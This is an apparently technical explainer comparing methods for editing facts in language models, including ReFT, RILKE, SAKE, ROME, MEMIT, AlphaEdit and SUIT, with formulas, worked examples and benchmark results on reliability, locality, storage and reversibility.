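where $p_\varepsilon$ is the output distribution with noise $\varepsilon$, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This asks the function to behave the same throughout a small region around the edit, which is the kind of generality that causes the conflict in the theorem. RILKE can afford it because the function doesn't run at all on most unrelated prompts.

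The main benchmark, UnKE, requires paragraph-length answers. For example, the target answer to "What is George Rankin's occupation?" describes a career in city and state politics over several sentences. The model generates its own answer, and a sentence-embedding model scores how close it is in meaning to the target, with 1 as a perfect match. Liu, Chen and colleagues also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and ran a separate test on 3,000 ZsRE facts.

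| Llama 3.1 8B | UnKE: original question | UnKE: rephrased | MMLU | ZsRE: reliability | ZsRE: generality | ZsRE: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RILKE | 1.000 | 0.963 | 62.2% | 99% | 71% | 94% |
| WISE | 0.681 | 0.673 | 58.4% | 62% | 60% | 100% |
| GRACE | 0.810 | 0.521 | 59.4% | 46% | 1% | 100% |

The UnKE and MMLU columns show scores after 1,000 edits. The unedited model scored 63.3% on MMLU. On Qwen2.5 7B, RILKE scored 0.999 on the original UnKE questions and 0.893 on rephrasings, with almost no loss on MMLU.

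Separate functions solve the overwriting problem. Reliability was 99% after 3,000 edits, compared with 48% for plain ReFT on a similar model after 1,000. The noise penalty raised the score on rephrased UnKE questions from 0.909 to 0.963. But the comparison leaves out BaFT and ReFT with one shared set of functions. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe BaFT as supporting only single edits, although the BaFT paper tested up to 1,000.

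### What separate functions cost

RILKE's 1,000 functions take up 96.1 MiB, compared with 224 MiB for WISE. However, WISE's copied matrix stays the same size, while RILKE grows by about 0.1 MiB per fact. At that rate, RILKE would take up more space than WISE after around 2,300 edits, fewer than the ZsRE test used.

RILKE can save space by letting similar facts share a function. It clusters the keys so that similarity within each group is at least 0.9, and splits any group with more than 16 facts. This reduced 1,000 functions to 306 and the storage to 29.4 MiB, but the score on rephrasings fell from 0.963 to 0.901. Storage fell in exact proportion to the number of functions, so the storage figures apparently leave out the keys. Routing still requires all 1,000 keys, which would add about 8 MiB at two bytes per number.

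When facts share a function and arrive one at a time, training on new facts can again overwrite old ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this on ten groups averaging 13 facts each. Training on each group's facts together gave scores of 1.000 on the original questions and 0.834 on rephrasings, while training on the same facts in sequence gave 0.742 and 0.723. It is therefore better to retrain a group's function on all its facts when adding a new one, which requires keeping the old edit requests.

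The extra function barely slows generation, which took 5.68 seconds for 256 tokens with RILKE and 5.64 seconds without it. Training took 58 seconds per edit, compared with nine seconds for a ReFT edit in the earlier recipe, but RILKE's answers were also much longer and the hardware may have differed.

### When the router picks the wrong function

When each fact has its own function, the method has to search for the one that matches each prompt. In the grouped version of RILKE, the router sent more than 93% of rephrased UnKE questions to the right function and applied no function to more than 98% of 5,000 MMLU questions. MMLU's exam questions are easy to reject, though, because they look nothing like the edits.

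One of RILKE's own examples shows how an edit could affect a similarly worded question about someone else. The edited question asks about Bae Geu-rin's achievements in the fashion industry. A rephrasing has a similarity of 0.98 to it, and a question about William Watson's achievements in medicine has a similarity of 0.93. Both scores are above the threshold of 0.9, so if nobody had edited a fact about Watson, the router would apply Bae Geu-rin's function to his question unless another key was closer. Liu, Chen and colleagues present the example as a success because the rephrasing scores higher.

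The ZsRE results fit this concern. RILKE's locality was 94% on Llama and 86% on Qwen, while WISE scored 100% on both. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that a wrongly chosen function does little harm because it acts only in a small subspace, and they found that scores stayed stable on the few MMLU questions that triggered a function. But a small subspace doesn't guarantee that the harm will be small, for the reasons given earlier.

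Routing also gets harder as the number of facts grows. With 15,000 ZsRE edits, the router's first choice was correct only 51% of the time. RankRAG, a document-retrieval method with an extra ranking step, did no better, at 48%. Some mistakes come from single words. "What is Žarko Petan's occupation based on the evidence provided?" belongs to a group of questions about careers, but the router sent a rephrasing that began "What does the evidence suggest" to a group of questions about evidence.

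### SAKE: editing a set of prompts

RILKE adds random noise to cover rephrasings, but real rephrasings don't vary at random. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) instead represents a fact by about 100 prompts written by a language model. For the president edit, these would include different wordings and prompts about some of the edit's consequences, such as "The son of the US president is".

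SAKE records two hidden states for each prompt, both at the last token after the final layer. The source state comes from the prompt alone. The target state comes from the same prompt preceded by an instruction not to mention the old answer and to repeat the sentence with the new one. With this instruction, the unedited model is about to give the new answer, so its hidden state is a realistic target. LoReFT's training has no such target.

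The next step is a linear map that turns the cloud of source states into the cloud of target states. In one dimension, with means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ and standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$, it is

$$h \;\mapsto\; \mu_t + \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}(h - \mu_s)$$

If the source states have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the targets have mean 6 and standard deviation 2, a state at 3 moves to 8. Adding only the difference between the means would move it to 7. For full hidden states, the map is $Ah + b$ with

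$$A = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s$$

where $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ are the covariance matrices, which describe how the numbers in each cloud vary together. This is the optimal transport map, the one that moves the states the least overall if both clouds are normally distributed. Unlike LoReFT, it can change the hidden state in any direction.

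SAKE computes an embedding of each new prompt and applies the map only if the embedding is close enough to the centre of the source prompts' embeddings. A larger distance threshold applies the map to more rephrasings, but also to more unrelated prompts.

On 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B, SAKE produced the new answer on 98% of edit prompts and 82% of rephrasings, and preserved 86% of neighbouring facts. ROME scored 100%, 68% and 93% on the same measures, so SAKE handled rephrasings better but preserved fewer neighbouring facts. Replacing SAKE's map with a constant vector cut success on rephrasings from 82% to 41%. In a smaller test, SAKE reached 84% on rephrasings with 50 prompts.

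SAKE still often failed on questions about the consequences of an edit. On RippleEdits, it correctly answered 44% of one kind of two-step question and 28% of another, compared with 28% and 8% for ROME. It preserved 57% of other facts about the edited subject, compared with 30% for ROME, but this second comparison is shaky because ROME scored 53% on the same kind of test with the same model in the MEGA experiments described earlier. SAKE also doesn't handle reversed relations, such as asking which office Donald Trump holds.

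More prompts don't help every method. Scialanga and colleagues also gave MEMIT ten consequences alongside each edit, and on Llama 2 it did worse than ROME given a single prompt on three of the four RippleEdits tests. ReFT could train on such prompts without changing its formula, but SAKE's results don't show how well that would work or how hundreds of maps would interact. Each SAKE edit has its own map, which makes edits easy to add and remove, but with many edits the software would have to choose between overlapping regions, much as RILKE does.

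### ALOE: a learned address inside the model

RILKE and GRACE compare raw hidden states, as the model produces them. Li and colleagues tested how well raw states distinguish two facts about the same subject by comparing each question with the right edit and with edits for other relations of that subject. Raw states ranked the right edit above a wrong one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A comparison trained on rephrasings and same-subject questions did so 99.8% of the time. With 16 edits to choose from, raw states picked the right one in 31% of cases and the trained comparison in 86%. A different layer might give better raw states, but these results suggest that methods using them could confuse edits about the same subject, such as the president and the capital of the United States.

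ALOE builds the trained address into one feed-forward layer. If $W$ is the layer's output matrix and $h$ its input, the edited layer computes

$$F(h) = Wh + \sum_{i} g_i(h)\,u_i$$

In ALOE, each edit $i$ has a write vector $u_i$ and a gate $g_i(h)$ between 0 and 1. The gate depends on how well the direction of $h$ matches the edit's address vector, and it is exactly zero when the match is poor. The feed-forward output feeds directly into the hidden state, so ALOE resembles BaFT with one direction for each fact, but it changes the model's own layer and its storage grows with every edit.

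Li and colleagues first learn the addresses from rephrasings, unrelated prompts and questions about the same subject. They then adjust the addresses on hidden states recorded while the model generates text, because these differ from the states on prepared prompts. Finally, they set a threshold for each gate and then fit all the write vectors together.

ALOE was tested with 839 to 1,301 edits on three datasets and three models. It gave the exact new answer on 95.5% to 99.9% of edit prompts, and locality was 98.1% to 100%, but generality was only 21.7% to 47.2%. These scores count only complete answers, so they aren't comparable with BaFT's 60%. ALOE fits all its edits together, which avoids the overwriting that occurred with ReFT and BaFT in continual editing.

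After 839 CounterFact edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the correct gate averaged 0.86 on the original prompts but 0.057 on rephrasings, so most rephrasings never received the edit. The strict thresholds also protect other facts, since locality fell by 96.5 points without the step that sets them. The trained comparison recognized rephrasings well, but the final gates rarely open for them. Some of that ability must be lost when ALOE turns the comparison into fixed address vectors and thresholds.

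### Choosing edits by their text

LightEdit, a method by Jung and colleagues, chooses which edits apply to a question without using the edited model's hidden states. It stores each new fact as text, retrieves the facts that look most relevant to the question, and passes each one with the question to a small language model trained to classify whether the fact applies. It then adds the selected facts to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token. If no facts are selected, the original model answers as usual.

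On ZsRE, LightEdit scored 95% for reliability, 95% for generality and over 99% for locality. On CounterFact, where the unrelated prompts are much closer to the edits, it scored over 99%, 81% and 98%. Comparing the two texts directly seems to work far better for recognizing rephrasings than using a fixed distance between hidden states, but it requires running a second model on every question.

The same selector could switch on a ReFT function instead of adding text to the prompt. For the president edit, one could train that function on many wordings, as in SAKE, and the selector on near misses such as prompts about the French president and the US capital. This would be a sensible next experiment, since the tests of RILKE suggest that separate ReFT functions reproduce their facts almost perfectly and fail mainly because of routing errors.

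## Compared with editing the model's weights

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit have to solve the same write and address problems as ReFT, but they solve both by changing weight matrices in the model's feed-forward steps. A feed-forward step expands the hidden state into a longer vector $k$, multiplies $k$ by an output matrix $W$, and adds the result, $v = Wk$, to the hidden state. In Llama 3 8B, $k$ has 14,336 numbers and $v$ has 4,096.

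*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats $W$ as a memory that returns a value $v$ for each key $k$. These are different from the keys and values in attention. Editing a fact then means changing the value the memory returns for one key.

### ROME: one new entry in the memory

ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, it takes three steps:

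1. Find the key. Put 50 short random texts in front of the name "Space Needle", run the model on each, and average the vector $k$ at the last token of the name in one middle layer. Call the average $k_*$.
2. Find the value. Use gradient descent to find a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the feed-forward output at that token. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
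3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$.

Step 2 is itself an edit of a hidden state. Like ReFT, it leaves the weights frozen and uses gradient descent to find a vector that produces the new answer. ROME differs in what it does next, which is to write the result into the weights:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk_*}$$

The matrix $C$ describes which directions keys usually point in, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. Among all the matrices that return exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$, the edited weight matrix changes the values of ordinary keys the least, measured by total squared error.

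An example with two-dimensional keys and values shows what $C$ does. Suppose $W$ returns every key unchanged, and the edit should make it return (1, 3) for the key (1, 1). Ordinary text uses the first direction more than the second, so let $C$ be diagonal with entries 4 and 1.

1. The current value is (1, 1), so the edit has to add (0, 2).
2. $C^{-1}k_*$ is (0.25, 1), and its product with $k_*$ is 1.25.
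3. $\Lambda$ is therefore (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6).
4. For any key $k$, the edit adds (0, 1.6) times $0.25k_1 + k_2$.

The edited key gets 1.6 × 1.25 = 2, as intended. The key (1, 0), which lies along the common direction, gets 0.4, and the key (0, 1) gets 1.6. Without $C$, both would get 1. ROME protects common keys by shifting the disturbance onto rare ones, but it doesn't eliminate it.

### MEMIT: many entries at once

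ROME inserts one fact at a time and requires an exact match. With many facts, the keys overlap, and a change that fits one exactly can spoil another. MEMIT therefore looks for the best compromise. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the keys of the new facts, $V_1$ their wanted values, and $K_0$ the keys of facts to preserve. MEMIT minimizes the sum of two squared errors:

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - WK_0\|^2$$

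The solution has a closed form, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write out as

$$\Delta = E\,K_1^T\,(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}, \qquad E = V_1 - WK_1$$

(They write $R$ for $E$, but here $R$ always means LoReFT's projection matrix.) Nobody can list everything a model knows, so $K_0$ usually comes from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective and differ mainly in whether they enforce the new fact exactly or include its error among those they minimize.

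In the two-number example, with $K_0K_0^T$ equal to $C$, MEMIT adds 1.11 to the output for the edited key, where ROME adds 2, and 0.22 to the output for the key (1, 0), where ROME adds 0.4. It stores the new fact less accurately to disturb the old ones less. In practice, MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers.

This let MEMIT handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods, according to *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced it. The paper also notes that because MEMIT uses the subject's name as the key, "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

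### AlphaEdit: a projection that protects chosen inputs

AlphaEdit replaces MEMIT's compromise with a constraint. It computes a projection matrix $P$ that removes from any key the part lying in directions that the preserved keys use. For a preserved key nothing remains, so $PK_0 = 0$. If the weight change has the form $\Delta P$, then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The matrix returns the same values as before for all the preserved keys, however large $\Delta$ is. AlphaEdit then minimizes the error on the new facts, with penalties on the size of the change and on its effect on earlier edits, whose keys form the matrix $K_p$. The resulting change is

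$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = E\,K_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

Suppose the key (1, 0) in the example belongs to a fact that must stay the same. $P$ then sets the first number of every key to zero. Ignoring the penalties, the edit adds twice the key's second number to the value's second number. It adds 2 for the edited key (1, 1) and nothing for the protected key, but it also adds 2 for the key (0, 1), which is more than ROME added.

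The guarantee has three limits in practice. First, real keys have at least a small component in every direction, so an exact null space would leave little or no room for edits. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^T$ is below 0.01, which makes the protection approximate. Second, the protection covers only keys that resemble the Wikipedia sample. Third, a prompt produces one key for every token, so the model's answer is certain to stay the same only if all those keys are protected.

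### Projecting inputs and projecting outputs

AlphaEdit and LoReFT both use a projection, but they apply it at opposite ends of the edit:

| | AlphaEdit | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the vector | $\Delta Pk$ | $R^T\big((A-R)h + b\big)$ |
| The projection limits | which inputs cause a change | which directions the change can take |
| Guarantee | protected inputs give the same output | everything perpendicular to the subspace stays the same |
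| Not covered | inputs outside the protected set | how far any input moves |

ReFT and weight editing can both make low-dimensional changes, so this property does not distinguish them. A ROME edit adds a multiple of the same vector $\Lambda$ for every key, so the immediate change has one dimension. A rank-12 ReFT edit has twelve dimensions in each layer.

For ReFT to give AlphaEdit's guarantee, the change would have to be zero on every protected state. The rows of $R$ are independent, so $R^Tc$ is zero only when $c$ is zero. The condition is therefore

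$$(A - R)h + b = 0 \quad \text{for every protected state } h$$

LoReFT's usual training doesn't enforce this, but we can build it in. If we append a 1 to each hidden state and join $A - R$ and $b$ into one matrix $G$, the change becomes $R^TG$ times the longer state. If we then project the rows of $G$ onto the space orthogonal to all the longer protected states, as AlphaEdit does with $\Delta$, the change is zero on those states.

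The earlier rank-one edit moved the intended state (1, 2, 3) by 1.8 and the unrelated state (−2, 1, 0.5) by 3.35. The edit's $G$ is (−0.5, −0.8, 0.3, 3), and the unrelated state with a 1 appended is (−2, 1, 0.5, 1).

1. The squared length of the longer unrelated state is 6.25, so the projection subtracts 3.35 / 6.25 = 0.536 times that state from $G$.
2. This gives (0.572, −1.336, 0.032, 2.464), which moves the unrelated state by exactly zero.
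3. The intended state now moves by only 0.46. Multiplying $G$ by 3.9 restores the shift of 1.8 and still leaves the unrelated state alone.

The multiplication also enlarges the shift of every unprotected state, so the protection has a drawback, as it did with AlphaEdit. With functions in several layers, the protected states could all come from the unedited model, because if the first function doesn't change a prompt's states, the second receives the same states that the unedited model would produce.

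The main doubt is whether a hidden state has enough dimensions to allow an edit under this constraint. AlphaEdit works with 14,336 numbers per key in Llama 3 8B, whereas LoReFT would have only 4,096 plus the constant. If the protected states spanned all these directions, the only function that met the constraint would change nothing. Liu and colleagues didn't test such a constraint, and BaFT's locality loss only discourages changes on unrelated prompts. Testing one would be a natural experiment for anyone who wants more from ReFT than an empirical locality score.

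### SUIT: limits on both sides

AlphaEdit restricts how $W$ can change but not the search for the key and the value. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) restricts both the key and the value. For the key, it finds the directions that the keys of 10,000 subjects most strongly share, and removes them from the edited subject's key. The edit then depends on what distinguishes that subject, such as the browser Chrome, from other subjects.

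On the output side, the change to the hidden state uses only two learned directions of length one. Increasing the state along $w_1$ should promote the new answer, and decreasing it along $w_2$ should suppress the old one. SUIT swaps the two coordinates:

$$h^* = h + (w_2^Th - w_1^Th)\,w_1 + (w_1^Th - w_2^Th)\,w_2$$

Suppose an edit changes Chrome's developer from Google to Apple, and the state's coordinates are 1 along $w_1$ and 5 along $w_2$. If the two directions are at right angles, the edit changes the coordinates to 5 and 1.

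SUIT's change is a special case of LoReFT's formula, $h + R^T(Ah + b - Rh)$. The formula gives exactly SUIT's change if the rows of $R$ are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the rows of $A$ are the same two vectors in reverse order, and $b$ is zero. SUIT computes this change for the edited fact and then writes it into the weights with AlphaEdit's formula, while LoReFT recomputes its change for every prompt.

Park and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. They used only facts the model got right before editing, and scored the answers it generated.

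| Method | New answer | Rephrasings | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76.2 | 74.0 | 28.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 88.7 | 31.0 |
| SUIT | 99.7 | 90.3 | 74.2 |

SUIT preserved more than twice as many neighbouring facts as AlphaEdit, and its edits succeeded at least as often. The advantage was smaller on two other models. SUIT preserved 68% of neighbouring facts on GPT-J, compared with 49% for AlphaEdit, and 72% on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 43%.

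Much of AlphaEdit's damage seems to come from key directions that many subjects share. On prompts about neighbouring facts, these directions accounted for 81% of the squared size of AlphaEdit's change in the first edited layer, compared with 2% for SUIT. Restricting either the key side or the output side of the edit gave a better overall score than AlphaEdit, and restricting both gave the best score.

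The output-side result is encouraging for ReFT because it suggests that changing an answer takes very few directions. The researchers split the unrestricted change that earlier methods would use into two parts. The part in the plane of $w_1$ and $w_2$ had 24% of the change's squared length and gave the new answer a probability of 0.67, while the part with the other 76% gave it 0.59. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the plane, which was trained to promote the new answer.

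### Turning a hidden-state edit into a weight edit

A hidden-state edit and a weight edit can have the same effect on one prompt. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every swap along one direction in the expanded feed-forward vector $k$, some rank-one change to $W$ alters the feed-forward output by the same amount at the same token. They chose the rank-one change that adds the least variation for other keys, much as ROME does.

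The algebra extends to LoReFT. Suppose a function adds $R^Tc_0$ to the hidden state after some layer at one token, and the feed-forward key at that token is $k_0$. The weight change

$$\Delta = R^Tc_0\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_0)^T}{k_0^TC^{-1}k_0}$$

adds the same vector, because multiplying it by $k_0$ gives $R^Tc_0$. The feed-forward output is the last thing that a layer adds to the hidden state, so the state after the layer is also the same at that token.

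The two edits differ everywhere else. The weight change is permanent and applies to every token, including earlier ones in the same prompt, in proportion to how well each key matches $k_0$. The LoReFT function acts only at its chosen positions but computes a new change at each one. The methods therefore differ mostly in how they affect other prompts, which has to be measured by experiment.

### Scores after a single edit

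Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing ReFT alongside ROME, MEMIT, AdaLoRA and FT-L. The table shows their results as percentages after one edit, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B for WikiData and the base version for ZsRE.

| Method | WikiData recent: reliability | WikiData recent: portability | WikiData recent: locality | ZsRE: reliability | ZsRE: generality | ZsRE: locality |
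|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 100 | 60 | 71 | 100 | 95 | 94 |
| ROME | 97 | 55 | 55 | 96 | 91 | 98 |
| MEMIT | 97 | 56 | 52 | 95 | 90 | 99 |
| AdaLoRA | 100 | 65 | 56 | 100 | 90 | 92 |
| FT-L | 56 | 41 | 44 | 57 | 53 | 96 |

On the WikiData facts, ReFT matched the best reliability and had by far the best locality, while AdaLoRA did better on portability, which is measured with questions about an edit's consequences. The other methods' WikiData scores come from an earlier paper, so small differences in set-up could have affected them. Liu and colleagues ran every method themselves on Llama 3 8B, and ReFT still led on locality, with 62% to ROME's 49% and AdaLoRA's 45%. AdaLoRA no longer led on portability, scoring 61% to ReFT's 62%.

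The order for locality reversed on ZsRE, where ROME and MEMIT scored higher than ReFT. The same happened on Llama 3, where ReFT scored 93%, ROME 96% and MEMIT 98%.

The locality prompts may explain this reversal, since they mostly concern the edited subject on WikiData but not on ZsRE. ROME and MEMIT use the subject's name as their key, which should hurt them on WikiData and help them on ZsRE. ReFT acts at the end of every prompt, so it can change answers to questions about any subject. But its effect can also depend on the tokens after the subject's name, which specify what is being asked about the subject.

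Neither ROME nor ReFT is more local in general. After changing the model's answer about who the US president is, a ROME user should mainly check other questions about the United States, while a ReFT user should also check questions about other countries.

ReFT's results depended less on the choice of model than ROME's did. On Gemma 1.1 7B, ReFT's ZsRE reliability stayed at 100% after one edit, while ROME's fell to 75%. ReFT only needs a hidden state it can change and a loss it can minimize, whereas ROME needs a suitable layer, the right token and a feed-forward step that behaves like a memory.

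### What AlphaEdit achieved

Liu and colleagues didn't include AlphaEdit, so any comparison with it is indirect. Fang and colleagues reported that after 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 98.9% of edit prompts and 94.2% of rephrasings. Its score on neighbouring facts was 67.9%, down from 89.5% before editing. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the released code and got almost the same results, at 99.3%, 93.4% and 69.0%.

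These scores only compare probabilities. Li and colleagues instead required complete answers when they compared AlphaEdit with ALOE on streams of 839 edits from CounterFact, 1,266 from the mixed benchmark KnowEdit and 1,301 from ZsRE.

| Benchmark | Llama 2: new answer | Llama 2: rephrasings | Llama 2: locality | Llama 3.1: new answer | Llama 3.1: rephrasings | Llama 3.1: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
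| CounterFact | 82.1 | 12.9 | 83.8 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 32.5 |
| KnowEdit | 96.9 | 80.1 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 79.8 | 57.8 |
| ZsRE | 97.7 | 89.1 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 90.1 | 52.7 |

AlphaEdit was clearly better at retaining many edits than a single set of ReFT functions, whose ZsRE reliability was 58% on Llama 2 and 48% on Llama 3 after 1,000 edits. The true gap may be larger, because the ReFT scores almost certainly include credit for partly correct answers.

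Locality is less clear. AlphaEdit preserved every unrelated ZsRE answer on Llama 2 but only about half on Llama 3.1. On CounterFact, it preserved 32.5% of neighbouring facts on Llama 3.1, close to the 31.0% that Park and colleagues measured on Llama 3. AlphaEdit can therefore lose about two-thirds of neighbouring facts despite its proof of preservation. The proof holds for the sampled keys, but many neighbouring facts in these models evidently fall outside its protection.

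The reproduction also found that AlphaEdit doesn't work on every model. It worked well on Qwen2.5 3B, but after editing, Gemma 2 2B gave the new answer for under 1% of ZsRE edits, down from 11% before. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra normalization after Gemma 2's feed-forward step, which stops the change to $W$ from adding directly to the hidden state. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that failure is less informative because the unedited Phi-3 already scored close to chance on the CounterFact tests.

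Suresh and Hariharan's longer runs are hard to interpret. After 5,000 edits, efficacy on CounterFact was 48 to 49% on all four models tested, which could mean that the protected space had filled up. But GPT-J's score was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, which would be odd if the space were full. They leave open whether a fault in the evaluation caused these results. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text, and couldn't tell whether the editing or the released code caused it. Park and colleagues saw no such effect after 1,000 edits, when AlphaEdit's fluency score was 633.6 and the unedited model's was 634.9.

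There is still good theoretical reason to expect some decline. AlphaEdit computes $P$ once, from the original knowledge, and protects earlier edits only through a penalty. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) showed in *EvoEdit* that this penalty grows as edits accumulate and increasingly restricts new ones. Their method instead updates the projection after each round of edits, removing the directions that the latest facts use.

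### Time, storage and running cost

ReFT was faster than ROME for a single edit. On an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, Liu and colleagues measured these averages in seconds:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 1.1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| FT-L | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| MEMIT | 20 | 25 | not tested |
| AdaLoRA | 26 | 29 | 44 |
| ROME | 27 | 25 | 52 |

ROME and MEMIT also need statistics about ordinary keys, and AlphaEdit needs a projection matrix for each layer it edits. For Llama 3 8B, each matrix is 14,336 by 14,336, or about 206 million entries. AlphaEdit computes these matrices only once per model, so Fang and colleagues describe the extra time as negligible.

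A ROME edit takes less storage than a ReFT edit. It consists of two vectors, which for Llama 2 7B have 4,096 and 11,008 numbers, or 15,104 in total. The ReFT recipe uses 393,264. ReFT's reputation for using few parameters comes from comparisons with LoRA and other training methods, not with ROME.

A weight edit doesn't change the model's size or structure, so any software that could run the original can run the edited version. The same is true of LoRA, because the software can store $W + BA$ as a single matrix.

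ReFT can't be merged this way. The LoReFT function also amounts to multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant, but the model has no weight matrix at that point to absorb them. The hidden state passes directly from one layer to the next, which is why *ReFT* describes the residual stream as "weightless". Even if there were such a matrix, merging would apply the edit at every position.

ReFT needs a hook, a piece of code that interrupts the model at the chosen layers and changes the hidden states. This adds little computation. Four rank-12 functions take about 590,000 multiplications per token (about 147,000 each), compared with roughly 8 billion for an 8-billion-parameter model. But the serving software must support hooks, find the right positions in every prompt and, in the fact-editing recipe, keep applying the functions to each generated token. A company that uses somebody else's hosted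 model, or ships a plain file of weights to its customers, may not be able to do this.

### Removing an edit

A ReFT edit is also easy to undo, because switching off the hook restores the original model exactly. The software can also apply an edit for one user and not for another. Facts can be switched on or off individually only if each has its own functions. When 1,000 facts share one set of functions, as in the continual-editing tests, removing a single fact requires retraining.

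Weight edits can also be reversed, but this takes more care. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes ROME's change as the product of a column vector and a row vector, $uv^T$. Anyone who kept both vectors can undo the edit by subtracting their product from the weights. People who receive only the edited weights don't have these vectors, but the paper shows that the edit leaves traces that help identify the edited layer and relation.

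Subtracting an edit becomes less reliable after several have been made, because ROME computes each new edit from the already edited weights. In the two-number example, the first edit made the memory return 0.4 as the second number for the key (1, 0). If a later edit is meant to raise that number to 1, ROME adds only the missing 0.6. Subtracting the first edit then lowers the number to 0.6, and the model may no longer recall the later fact.

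### What happens to the old fact

ReFT leaves the old fact in the weights by design, so the model answers "Joe Biden" again as soon as somebody removes the hook. ROME and MEMIT may seem to have an advantage here because they change the matrix that supposedly stores the fact.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that weight edits mostly suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. They edited GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B with false facts from CounterFact, such as Marie Curie discovering krypton instead of radium. For each combination of method and model, they then trained a single mask that sets some entries of an edited matrix to zero. They trained it on 3,000 edits to make the old answer more probable than the new one, and tested it on 1,700 others.

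The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the entries in the matrix. On the unseen edits, the old answer became more probable than the new one in 68 to 82% of cases for ROME and 70 to 78% for MEMIT. The model's top prediction also matched the unedited model's in 60 to 78% of cases. The masks contained no information about these facts, so most of the old answers must still have been available in the model.

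Holmov and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the signal that an edit adds. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edited layer contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as the same layer normally contributes to a true one. Attention in later layers drew heavily on this signal, while later feed-forward steps behaved much as before. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Since some edits still worked without the masked weights, the researchers' conclusion that these weights are necessary for an edit is a little too strong.

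They didn't test AlphaEdit. It finds its values in much the same way as MEMIT, so the result could well apply to it too, but it chooses weight changes differently, which might make a shared mask less effective.

Suppression would help explain why weight edits often fail on questions about an edit's consequences, because the model may still reach the old fact by another route. ReFT has the same weakness, and on the WikiData facts its portability was only slightly better than ROME's. None of these methods safely deletes private or dangerous information from a model that others can download.

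### Which method suits which need

ReFT is a good first choice for editing one fact or a few if the user controls the software that runs the model. It was fast, reached perfect reliability on most single edits, and disturbed other facts about the same subject less than the alternatives. It is especially suitable for temporary corrections, edits that only some users should receive, and experiments that compare a model with and without an edit.

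If the edited model has to be an ordinary weights file, ROME is a reasonable choice for changing a single fact, particularly when the priority is to keep answers about other subjects unchanged. AdaLoRA's changes can also be merged into the weights and may do better on questions about the consequences of an edit, but it preserved fewer unrelated answers on ZsRE.

One shared set of ReFT functions is unsuitable for editing hundreds or thousands of facts. AlphaEdit retained far more edits, and in tests by SUIT's developers, SUIT preserved many more neighbouring facts than AlphaEdit. Both should be tested on the exact model before use, because AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2 and its locality was uneven on Llama models. Someone who can run hooks can also use a separate ReFT function for each fact, as in RILKE, which avoids overwriting but needs a router.

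Weight editing may also be able to make changes that ReFT cannot. Liu and colleagues list as an open question whether editing representations can teach a model everything that updating its weights can. Single ReFT edits are almost perfectly reliable for short factual answers, which suggests that any such limit rarely matters for them. It could matter more for knowledge that has to influence many different kinds of answers.
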